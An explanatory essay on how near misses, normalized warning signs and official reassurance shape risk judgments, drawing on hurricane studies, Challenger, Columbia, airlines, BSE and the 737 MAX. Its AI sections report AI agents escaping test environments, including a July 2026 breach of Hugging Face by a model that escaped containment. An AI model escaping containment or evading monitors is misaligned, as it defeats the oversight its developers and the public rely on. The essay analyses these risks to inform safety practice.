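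In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and made riskier decisions. Recognising it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged people to protect themselves. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a household before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

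The effect of a near miss depends on which details people dwell on, so near misses don't always make people complacent. A town that has escaped a hurricane may become more careful if people keep talking about the tree that fell across an empty bed, and less careful if they talk about how well the roofs held.

The two readings may not have equally strong effects, though. In another hurricane experiment, people who had learned of a near miss without bad consequences took fewer precautions than people who had learned of one with vivid bad consequences or people who had no information about a near miss. The harmless near miss had made people more optimistic in general, but not more willing to take risks, and this optimism partly explained why they did less. A frightening account of a near miss may therefore do little more than offset the reassurance that a harmless one would have given. That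 is still useful, but it may not make people more careful than they were before.

Interpreting a near miss as a sign of vulnerability can counter complacency, but the effect may not last. *The Perception of Terrorist Events to Improve Risk Communication*, a project summary from CREATE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California, notes that this interpretation encourages protective action "at least initially".

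In *Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) studied how people come to see an event as a resilient or a vulnerable near miss, and measured both what shapes that interpretation and its effects. Visible damage seems to matter. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that when people escape unharmed, the event can seem to imply resilience, whereas harm leads them to associate it with vulnerability. A storm that cracks a window might therefore lead a homeowner to prepare more for the next year than a storm that passes a mile offshore, even if the offshore storm came closer to destroying the house.

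How someone interprets a near miss depends partly on the person. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents the Near-Miss Appraisal Scale, a questionnaire that measures how inclined someone is to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. The researchers tested 21 questions on 298 people recruited online and kept the ten that worked best. They used a statistical model that estimates the underlying trait from a person's answers, accounting for how informative each question is.

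Scores on the scale predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. To check that the scale measured something new, the researchers compared it with existing measures of risk taking and locus of control, the degree to which people believe they control what happens to them. They concluded that responses to near misses depend on people's general tendencies as well as on the event. If so, two engineers could understand all the facts in the same incident report and still reach opposite conclusions. However, predicting responses to one scenario is only modest evidence of a general trait, since someone who dismisses the risk of a storm may still take bank fraud seriously.

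### Evidence from people who were there

People may respond to a hypothetical storm differently from how they would act in a real one. In *Imagining Worse than Reality*, Reinhardt compared people who had evacuated from a disaster with survey respondents who were imagining one, and found that hypothetical disasters induced stronger reactions. Scenario studies may therefore exaggerate how much people would do to protect themselves. This exaggeration wouldn't by itself create a difference between a group with near-miss information and a group without it, because both are imagining the disaster, but it would make the size of the difference a poor guide to real life.

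Evidence from real near misses is mixed. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research on aftershock warnings following the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. Residents who had suffered no substantial damage in the first earthquake tended to expect little harm from later ones. The paper calls this "normalization bias" and connects it to the near-miss experiments. The residents had more reason for their confidence than laboratory participants did, since their houses had withstood a real earthquake, though a house weakened by the first earthquake might not withstand another.

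Farmers' reactions are more mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a paper on agricultural students in Ireland, reviews studies in which some farmers became more averse to risk after a near miss, while others came to see severe injury as less likely and felt more in control. Some evidence also suggests that the extra caution fades with time. The effect of near misses is hard to isolate by comparing farmers, because those who take more risks presumably have more near misses to begin with.

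Researchers surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas over five days in 2019 as Hurricane Dorian approached Florida, then surveyed 255 of the households again after the storm failed to make landfall there. People reported worrying less about flooding after the storm missed them. The follow-up is valuable because respondents had experienced a real near miss rather than imagining one. But worry should fall when a hurricane goes away, so identifying complacency would require knowing whether people became less worried than they had been before Dorian formed, or prepared less for the next storm.

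The hurricane experiments also leave out the influence of other people. Dillon notes that households partly follow their neighbours, and that researchers had not yet established which interpretation prevails in a group where some people had a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. Most public arguments about a near miss involve mixed groups like this.

### When someone meant to cause the harm

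A bomber whose device fails may build a better one, whereas a near miss doesn't make hurricanes more dangerous the next year. One might therefore expect people to see a failed attack as a sign of vulnerability, and to keep seeing it that way.

*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* (2014) reports a field study and two laboratory experiments. People's alarm rose after a failed attack and then declined, much as it does after a successful one. Over time, they came to believe that the attempt had been further from succeeding, which partly explained why they also came to think similar attacks less likely to be a serious risk. The event had not changed, so people were apparently remembering the near miss as something closer to a non-event.

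The perceived risk of terrorism in general faded more slowly than that of the specific kind of attack, and new attempts revived it. People also found it hard to judge how close an attempt had come to succeeding without others to compare it with, so people with different knowledge of past plots could judge the same attempt differently.

A related project found that people largely discounted a failed attack and the role of luck in preventing casualties. CREATE's *Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time* describes tests in which some participants received a "risk inoculation" message along with news of an attack. Those who got only the news were more likely to postpone going to a public event in the next few days and felt less able to cope. The researchers believed the message prompted more analytical thinking, but were still testing this. If they were right, a message can calm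 people without making them think less.

None of this isolates the effect of hostile intent, which would require comparing an attack with an otherwise identical accident. *Public Response to a Near‐Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario Varying in Causal Attributions* (Cui, Rosoff and John, 2018) came closer. It described a nuclear power plant that loses coolant but avoids a serious accident. The versions differed in the cause (a software failure, a cyberterrorist attack or an earthquake), in what prevented the accident (a fail-safe design, an expert's intervention or a coincidence), and in whether participants were told that the future risk of a radiation leak was certain or uncertain. The 773 respondents were divided among 18 versions, about 43 to each.

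People felt worse, saw more risk and were more inclined to avoid the danger when the cause was external, such as an earthquake, than when it was internal, such as a software failure. Continuing uncertainty had a similar effect. The difference between causes is slightly odd from an engineer's point of view, because an earthquake is little evidence of how the plant was run, whereas faulty software may still be running in other plants.

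Cui and colleagues emphasise their results on the cause and the uncertainty more than any on what had stopped the accident. Yet a fail-safe and a coincidence are nearly textbook examples of a resilient and a vulnerable near miss, respectively. People may need more than a mention of luck to feel that they have had a narrow escape.

Van Steen and his colleagues cite work by Schuetz and colleagues (2025) in which investors valued companies more highly after a near miss with ransomware than when no attack had taken place. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. These investors treated the near miss as a sign of resilience, and they might be right. A company that repels an attack has shown that its defences work, and if investors already assumed that every company faces such attacks, they have learned little new about the danger. The higher valuation would be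 much harder to justify if an employee had clicked on the criminals' link and the attack had failed only because somebody had already taken the site down.

### Applying the experiments to AI

None of these experiments used an AI incident. The closest are the nuclear scenario with faulty software and the ransomware attacks, but neither involves a system that pursues a task in ways its developers did not intend. Using this research to predict how people will respond to an escaped AI agent means assuming that several features of the storm and rover scenarios did not affect the results.

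The largest assumption concerns how people encounter the event. Participants in the hurricane experiments mostly read about their near misses, much as most people learn about AI incidents from the news rather than living through them. But the participants read as householders who had to decide something at once, such as whether to leave. Someone who reads that an AI agent broke into a company's servers has no such decision to make. She might later support a law or stop letting an agent handle her email, but by then her feelings about the breach may have faded or changed.

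News readers and AI engineers may also err in opposite directions. If the description–experience gap applies to AI, a vivid article about a remote catastrophe could lead readers to give it too much weight. An engineer who has watched fifty agents misbehave in testing without lasting damage is learning from experience, like the person pressing buttons, and is likely to give such a catastrophe too little weight. The experiments on near misses would then be a better guide to how people building AI react than to how the public does. A news reader may also be learning from experience if she has used a chatbot every day for two years without any trouble.

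Dillon's work suggests that visible harm, such as the damage done in the July breach of Hugging Face, would push people towards the vulnerable reading. A model that escapes its test environment and does nothing might reassure people more, even though containment would have failed in the same way. If the results from the nuclear scenario also apply to AI, people's reactions could depend heavily on whether they think of the model as faulty software or as an intruder.

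Finally, the experimenters could judge whether taking fewer precautions was a mistake because they supplied the failure data or the probability of damage. Nobody can supply that probability for AI, and a near miss can reasonably raise or lower someone's estimate of risk, depending on what they already knew. Evidence that people relax after an AI near miss would therefore not show whether they were wrong to relax.

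An inexpensive experiment could settle some of these questions. Researchers could give one group an account in which an AI agent escapes and a working monitor cuts it off, give a second group the same account except that a chance power cut stops the agent, and give a third group no incident at all. They could then ask everyone to estimate the probability of serious harm, rate how dangerous AI feels, and make a choice that costs money, such as paying for a safer but slower product. A follow-up two months later would show whether the second group still remembered that luck had stopped the agent.

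## How organisations come to treat warning signs as normal

When an organisation decides to live with a near miss, that decision can become a precedent for the next decision, which someone else may make. Careful people can therefore end up accepting a danger that none of them would have accepted at the start. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of this process, which she called the normalization of deviance, in her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on a freezing morning in January 1986.

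### The O-rings

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas, and each primary ring had a back-up ring behind it. Engineers had not expected the gas to damage the rings, but on some flights it did. They could inspect the rings only after the shuttle returned, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. They would then work out what had gone wrong, try a remedy such as heat-resistant putty, and fly again.

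Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes this process as a loop of five steps. A sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When the next flight came back with a damaged O-ring, the engineers compared the damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original standard. Small allowances compound under such a rule. An inspector who accepts wear up to 10% worse than the worst she has accepted before may, after ten rounds, be accepting 2.6 times as much wear as she did at first.

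From December 1982, NASA classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", meaning that their failure could destroy the shuttle and that they had no backup. In July 1985, after a secondary ring came back eroded, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) records that Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, regularly waived it. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that by January 1986 engineers had found erosion of the primary rings on 14 of 24 missions, including nine of the last ten. It also quotes a booster manager's explanation that the risk of erosion "was accepted and indeed expected". Erosion therefore no longer counted as an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight.

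On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued by teleconference against launching the next day. The forecast was about −1 °C, and they had too little data to say whether the rings would seal below 12 °C. Managers told them to provide evidence for their concern, then rejected a delay. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

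### Which decisions were reasonable

Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that each decision to launch made sense to the people who made it. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, and the engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Other warnings were weak, because they arose in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually the damage became so routine that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted. Every mission also had anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, so a damaged ring did not stand out. NASA did stop flights for dangers it recognised, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine.

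This is a good defence of the early decisions, because it is reasonable to think a repair worked when the next flight is cleaner. The defence is much weaker for 1985. Erosion on nine flights out of ten was evidence that the repairs were not working, and the damaged secondary ring showed that a primary seal had failed outright. The 24 launches without a disaster did not prove much either. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with losing as many as one shuttle in eight.

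The final decision is the hardest to defend, because the earlier flights had not tested the rings in such cold. Without that data, neither the engineers nor anyone else could show whether the launch was safe. Since a failure of the rings could kill the crew, this uncertainty was a good reason to wait for warmer weather.

The Rogers Commission judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan does. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the commission concluded that they knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to prevent a predictable accident. Vaughan puts more weight on the organisation around them. Deadlines mattered to NASA partly because its yearly funding from Congress depended on meeting them, so it would not delay the schedule to study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials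 knew about the O-rings but relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious the problem was. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, which does not require anyone to hide information.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If the managers were at fault, NASA could solve the problem by replacing them, and after the accident it did transfer or retire those responsible for the flawed decisions. It also began recording all anomalies and hired more safety staff, but budget cuts later reduced their number. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam punctured the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* shortly after lift-off, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February. Foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance matter, even though it violated the design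 requirements.

A similar pattern recurred 17 years later under different managers, which is good evidence for Vaughan's explanation. The board's agreement with her is weaker evidence than it might seem, because she worked on its staff and largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes. Vaughan warns that looking back from *Columbia* draws attention to the reforms that failed. Any accidents that reforms prevented are much harder to see.

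### The argument about AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) identifies four mechanisms in earlier disasters: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight. It argues that all four now operate at AI companies, though its evidence is much better for some than for others.

Production pressure makes safety work look like a delay, and eventually the people urging caution have to prove their case. The paper cites Chinese and American government documents that describe AI as a matter of national security and economic survival, which is fair evidence that the pressure exists. It also claims that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies just as it did at NASA. That claim rests mostly on analogy, because three of the four works cited for it date from 2018 or earlier and can't describe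 how companies decide whether to release today's models.

False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. According to the paper, when a model passes its tests and causes no trouble in use, people think this validates both the model and the tests. The paper's only concrete incident is the July breach of Hugging Face, which shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but not that earlier successes had led OpenAI to relax it. A closer example is Anthropic's August risk report, in which Anthropic relied partly on experience with earlier models, though it had also tested the current ones.

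As evidence of structural secrecy, the paper cites safety researchers who left AI companies and said publicly that products had taken priority over safety. This testimony is direct, but it comes only from people unhappy enough to leave. It also fits the concept poorly, because at NASA the structure of the organisation obscured how serious a known problem was, whereas a chief executive who understands a safety researcher's warning and releases the product anyway has made an informed choice. Evidence of structural secrecy would be a case in which a warning became weaker as it passed up the organisation, for instance because each summary of a test result left out more of the doubts.

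The evidence on oversight is the most solid, because companies' safety policies are public. AI developers largely define, carry out and enforce the policies meant to constrain them. The paper compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the regulator nominally oversaw. But "weak oversight" would describe AI more accurately than "erosion", which implies that oversight was once stronger. AI has never had an equivalent of American aviation's regulator, which had decades of experience.

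The whole theory has a similar difficulty, since people can't drift away from a standard that nobody has set. According to the paper, practices that would look deviant beside a mature standard become the standard in a new industry. That may well be true, but it makes the claim harder to test. NASA's engineers could compare the O-rings with a design requirement, whereas an AI company may have to decide what counts as an anomaly as it goes along.

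The paper acknowledges that it "cannot offer a smoking gun", and that the departures and revised safety policies would also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. It concedes that people in AI are more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but doubts that awareness is enough. It also proposes a way to distinguish learning from the normalization of deviance. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety, whereas if they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow moves by competitors. For example, dropping a required test would look like learning if researchers had just found the test useless, and like normalization if a rival had just released a better model. The two would be harder to tell apart if both happened in the same month, which is quite likely in a fast-moving industry.

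### When airlines learned from near misses

Commercial airlines offer better data because they have many near misses, few of which end in disaster. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, examined American carriers from 1990 to 2007 using fixed-effects Poisson regression. This method analyses counts of events and in effect compares each airline with itself over time, so an airline that was always safer than its rivals would not distort the result.

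In one study, airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and other airlines'. They also became safer after near misses with clear signs of serious danger, but not after other near misses. Neither the study's abstract nor the university's summary gives the size of the improvement, so it may have been small.

Airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents, according to Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. An engine fire would presumably qualify, but a steep, fast landing that ended safely might meet neither condition. Pilots had used such "slam dunk" approaches successfully at Burbank, California, before 5 March 2000, when Southwest Flight 1455 ran off the end of the runway, crashed through a metal fence and stopped near a petrol station.

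If AI developers learn in the same way, they will have trouble meeting the condition about past accidents. Agents escaping from their test environments are now familiar, but no escape has caused a catastrophe. Developers may therefore learn less from an escape than an airline would from an engine fire, even if the escape is more dangerous.

Even good counts of near misses can be hard to interpret. In one month, surveillance equipment at Atlanta's airport recorded 21 occasions when aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, more than at New York's Kennedy, Minneapolis and Memphis airports combined. But Atlanta was much busier. Per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, it had about eight such occasions, compared with five at Kennedy, nine at Minneapolis and 30 at Memphis. (Georgetown's summary puts Atlanta 31% above Minneapolis, which does not match the counts it gives.) Madsen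 and colleagues ask whether even figures adjusted for traffic reflect a greater danger of collision or greater skill at keeping aircraft close together.

The kinds of error an airline has made also seem to matter. In *Learning From Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan studied American airlines from 1983 to 1997 and found that accident rates generally fell more when an airline's earlier errors had varied causes. They think variety pushes investigators to search more widely instead of settling for a simple explanation such as blaming the pilot. An AI company might therefore learn less from ten escapes caused by the same misconfigured test than from ten with different causes.

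These studies followed airlines over time instead of starting from famous crashes, so they are better evidence than a set of disaster stories. But they support only part of the theory, because failing to improve after a near miss is different from becoming more careless. An airline that learns nothing from a near miss may still keep the same precautions.

### The missing harmless cases

The main objection to the theory is that its cases were chosen because they ended badly. *Challenger*, *Columbia*, the 737 MAX and the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island can't show how often an accepted anomaly turns out to be harmless. Suppose that 1,000 chemical plants each learn to live with a leaking valve, and ten of them explode. Investigators would find an accepted leak in all ten cases, although 99% of the plants that accepted one did not explode. To learn whether the leaks mattered, they would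 also need to know what happened at plants that repaired every leak. If one in 1,000 of those plants exploded, accepting leaks was associated with ten times the risk, but if ten in 1,000 did, the risk was the same.

Vaughan's account gives a hint of how many normalized anomalies may never lead to disaster. The shuttle flew with anomalies on many parts on every mission, and only two of these problems, those with the O-rings and the foam, destroyed a shuttle. A method for spotting dangerous normalization would have to pick out those two from all the rest without knowing the outcome.

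Leaving out uneventful cases can hide a danger as well as exaggerate one. The Rogers Commission plotted O-ring damage against temperature both for only the flights with damage and for all flights. The flights with damage had taken place in both cool and warm weather. Those without damage had all taken place in fairly mild or warm weather, so including them made the danger of cold much easier to see.

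The more recent *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* has the same problem. It examined how flight crews respond when somebody raises a safety concern, but transcripts were available only for flights that ended in an incident. Its stated limitations include the lack of data on how crews handle the same concerns on normal flights. If captains also dismiss first officers' concerns on thousands of safe flights, a dismissal before an incident is weak evidence about what caused it.

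*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* acknowledges that its three cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. To argue that the mechanisms are widespread, it cites Sedlar and colleagues' review of 33 studies, which it describes as finding consistent evidence in every industry examined. This evidence is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the studies did not measure how often accepted anomalies led to harm.

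Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used the phrase "normalization of deviance" or a close variant, and discarded those that did not discuss the idea. Such a search mostly finds papers by people who already thought the concept useful. Of the 33 studies, 21 relied on secondary data, and several of the others were case studies. One researcher coded all the texts, and the team used no formal tool to judge the studies' quality. They call their model "preliminary and untested". The evidence also varied more between industries than the AI paper suggests. Eight of the nine papers on process industries described people becoming desensitised to risk, but only three of the 14 on healthcare did.

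The review therefore does not answer the objection, but it shows that researchers in many industries have recognised the pattern, which is some reason to think NASA was not unique. A few of the studies looked at ordinary work. In one, train drivers on some routes routinely met cautionary signals throughout their journeys, so people do get used to warnings even when no disaster follows. Another paper in the review supports the objection, stating that shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely lead to serious safety problems.

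Tracking anomalies from the time they were accepted, including those that turned out to be harmless, would give a better answer. After the *Columbia* accident, NASA set up an engineering centre to do something similar. Vaughan reports that its staff were to go back to the start of the shuttle programme and check whether recurring problems that engineers had judged safe really were. An AI company could keep a list of every failed safety test it decided to tolerate, with the reason and what happened afterwards. After a few years, it would know how often harm had followed those decisions, though a low rate would be reassuring only if the company could survive the worst failure on the list.

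## What official and corporate reassurance does

After a failure, the people in charge usually know the most about it, so others have to rely on what they say. They can spare people a lot of worry by correctly saying that the danger is small, but if they are mistaken, inspectors, customers and even the people in charge may fail to deal with a serious danger.

Official investigators have examined two cases of mistaken reassurance in detail. One was the British government's assurance that beef was safe during the mad cow epidemic. The other was the advice that Boeing and its American regulator gave pilots after a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018.

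### Five reassuring claims

Suppose an office lift drops two floors before stopping, and the building manager writes to the tenants. She could make any of five claims, and each needs different evidence.

| What she tells the tenants | What would justify it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No one was hurt | Someone has checked on everybody who was in or near the lift | The next fall could kill people |
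| The fall was contained | An inspection shows that the emergency brake stopped the lift and that nothing else broke | The brake may not hold next time |
| The fault is fixed | Engineers have found the cause, repaired it and tested the lift with a full load | The lift next to it may have the same fault |
| Engineers are investigating | They can publish unwelcome findings, and the lift stays out of service until they finish | Almost anything, because they have not found the cause yet |
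| It was a special case | The cause was something the other lifts lack, such as a cable from a faulty batch | The other lifts may have different faults |

The claim that no one was hurt is the easiest to prove and the least informative, because a dangerous failure can injure no one, as when an empty lift falls. Saying that an incident was contained is a claim about how well the safeguards work. OpenAI made this claim when it announced that it had shut down the model behind the July 2026 breach. Calling an incident a special case is a claim about how often dangerous events occur, and it is easy to abuse because every accident has something unusual about it. NASA's engineers discounted some of the early O-ring damage by treating it as a special case.

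Outsiders can't check a repair just by waiting. A lift that falls about once in ten years has a 99% chance of getting through the next month even if nobody has repaired it. Even a completely successful repair leaves nothing to see, which is partly why people still argue about the year-2000 bug.

A promise to investigate is often the only honest thing to say on the first day. But tenants can't learn from that promise whether their lift is safe, so it matters most to them whether the building manager has taken it out of service.

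### British beef, 1986 to 1996

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. In the first half of 1987, the Ministry of Agriculture restricted what its staff could tell outsiders about the disease. By the end of that year, the epidemiologist John Wilesmith had traced it to cattle feed made partly from the remains of other animals. Officials were also beginning to worry that farmers were sending visibly sick cattle to be slaughtered for food. The government did not stop the practice until August 1988.

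Nobody knew whether people could catch BSE. The main reason for optimism was that people had eaten sheep with scrapie, a similar disease, for centuries without apparent harm. It was sensible to guess that beef was safe too, but this depended on BSE behaving like scrapie.

In February 1989, a working party led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood concluded that the risk to humans from BSE (mad cow disease) appeared remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. Over the next few years, ministers and officials repeated the conclusion far more often than the warning. The public inquiry into BSE, led by the judge Lord Phillips, later found that people had treated a provisional opinion as though it were scientific proof.

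In November 1989, the government took the precaution of banning from human food the cattle offal most likely to carry the infection, including the brain and spinal cord. Southwood's group had recommended only that manufacturers keep such offal out of baby food, so officials could present the wider ban as going beyond what the science required. Slaughterhouse workers therefore had little reason to think that lives might depend on how carefully they removed the spinal cord. In 1995, inspectors on unannounced visits found pieces of cord still attached to carcasses that had been passed as fit to eat.

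The comparison with scrapie had already become less comforting in May 1990, when vets reported that a Siamese cat had died of a similar disease. Cats were not known to catch scrapie. The Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, responded that everyone could eat British beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Acheson's assurance depended on the offal ban, which slaughterhouses were not following properly. Offering the burger gave no evidence that beef was safe, since the disease would take years to appear.

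The government reversed its position on 20 March 1996, after doctors had found ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in unusually young people. The Health Secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban. A week later, the European Union banned exports of British beef. The new disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

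The Phillips inquiry, which reported in October 2000, found that ministers and officials had believed the risk to people was remote and had not lied about it. But they were so preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. When Dorrell made his announcement, people felt betrayed. The inquiry also found that the government had failed to explain to those who had to enforce its precautions what the possible danger was.

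According to The Independent, the inquiry thought officials had felt "in their heart of hearts" that BSE would never harm people, even though many could see objectively that it might. This resembles the gap between stated and felt risk in Dillon and Tinsley's rover experiments. The inquiry also warned that advisory committees should not water down risk assessments for fear of alarming the public, as they had done repeatedly during the epidemic.

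Officials used too strong a word when they said "safe" in 1990, given what Southwood's group had written the year before. They also undermined their own precautions by playing down the reason for them, which would have been a mistake even if nobody had ever caught the disease. But it would be unfair to blame them simply because something unlikely happened. A one-in-fifty danger sometimes occurs, and someone who called it unlikely was still right.

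The number of deaths the reassurance caused is much less clear. If Dorrell was right about when the first victims were exposed, they were probably infected before Acheson and Gummer gave their assurances. Better enforcement of the offal ban could have protected people only after November 1989. Some of the most harmful mistakes may have been delays that came earlier, when few people had heard of BSE and there was little public alarm to calm.

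Ministers had hoped to protect confidence in beef, but the government lost credibility on food safety in general. Britain set up the Food Standards Agency in response to the crisis, and the trade publication Just Food described it as a source of the independent, straightforward advice that people had lacked. In 2001, Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the inquiry's three members, feared that its report would become a "£26m doorstop", Just Food reported. He complained that the officials handling an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations.

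### The 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. This was clearly not a near miss, so what followed is evidence about the effect of reassurance rather than about how people interpret a lucky escape.

The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX, a model that had been carrying passengers for only 17 months. It had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On Flight 610 the sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

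Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November about false readings from the sensor. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that made the advice compulsory for American airlines. Both notices told pilots to respond with an existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, the movable tail surface that MCAS controlled. Neither notice named MCAS, but Boeing did so in another message to airlines a few days later.

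The notices gave pilots useful information about the symptoms, but they also implied that the aircraft was safe enough to fly if pilots followed the procedure. Boeing officials gave similar reassurance on 27 November when they met leaders of the Allied Pilots Association, a pilots' union, who were angry that the Lion Air crew had not known about MCAS. One Boeing official replied that the procedure was the same whatever had caused the stabiliser to run away, and predicted that a software fix would be ready in perhaps six weeks. An official also told them that another crash would be even worse than the first and that Boeing would do everything it could to prevent one.

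Six days later, the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the 737 MAX fleet, even with the emergency directive in force, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). That would be about one crash every two years for 30 years, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

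The decision looks less reckless given what the estimate implied for the next few months. The FAA assumed that the fleet would eventually grow to 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would add up to only 233 such years. The chance of another crash before the fix was therefore about one in 40. That is alarmingly high for an airliner, but far lower than a forecast of 15 crashes suggests.

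But the estimate conflicted with the aircraft's record. The fleet had grown to about 240 by the time of the Lion Air crash. If it grew steadily, the MAX had flown for only about 170 aircraft-years by then. The notices would have had to make it more than 50 times as safe as that record suggested to bring the risk down to the FAA's figure. One crash is weak evidence about a rate, because it could have been very bad luck, but it was a good reason to question whether two notices could reduce the risk that much.

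The FAA had assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing had information that made this doubtful. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to such an activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would react in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the committee's staff found no evidence that it had told the FAA. If one pilot in ten, rather than one in 100, would have failed to respond correctly, the chance of a crash before July was about one in five.

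Unlike the building manager, Boeing also offered the reassurance that it had followed the rules. In a presentation to the FAA on 17 December, it acknowledged that it had not fully analysed what would happen if a single faulty sensor triggered MCAS, but concluded that there had been no "process violation or non-compliance". The FAA reviewed the matter early in 2019 and also found no non-compliance. Both may have been right, but in that case following the rules was not enough to make the aircraft safe.

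Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the two crashes. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A false sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. The pilots switched off the motor that moved the stabiliser, as the notices instructed, but the aircraft was flying very fast and they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They seem to have turned the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after most other regulators had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

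The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the decision to keep the aircraft flying as gambling with the public's safety. Democratic staff wrote its report after both crashes, when it was easy to see which warnings had mattered. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the second crash, told the committee in the agency's defense that it had not known the root cause of the Lion Air accident at the time. He later acknowledged in writing that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and the part MCAS played. Even if the agency had not known the cause, that would have been a reason to doubt that the aircraft was safe to keep flying.

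The reassurance worked in that airlines kept flying and buying the MAX. The notices may not have caused the second crash, since pilots would have known even less without them. Treating them as an adequate substitute for grounding the aircraft was the more harmful decision. Passengers could not judge the FAA's estimate because the public did not learn of it until a congressional hearing in December 2019.

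### Whether reassurance calms people

British officials feared that the public would overreact if officials spoke frankly about BSE. Experiments suggest that this fear had some basis, but also that mistaken reassurance can do harm.

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that conflicts over risk come less from public ignorance than from a lack of trust, which is much easier to lose than to gain. He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant near their home and to rate how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news generally had a much larger effect than good news. One of the few pieces of good news with a large effect was that a board of local people had the legal power to shut the plant down.

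Several things could explain this asymmetry. An accident happens on a particular day and gets into the newspapers, whereas a year of competent management is hard to notice. People who distrust a company may also avoid dealing with it, so they have fewer chances to discover that they were wrong. But the students were predicting their reactions to imaginary events, and the good and bad events may not have been equally important. A cover-up, for example, ought to change people's opinion of a plant more than a well-run training course does.

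If Slovic is right, officials should be very sure that something is safe before they promise that it is. If a false assurance lost ten times as much trust as a correct one gained, for example, officials would have to be right about 91% of the time to avoid losing trust overall. They would need to be right even more often if people took correct assurances for granted.

*New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys in which people's reactions to news depended partly on whether it was good or bad and partly on how much they already trusted the nuclear industry or the food supply. A failed assurance may therefore do less damage to a company that people already trust than to a distrusted rival, and even an accurate assurance may do little to help the rival.

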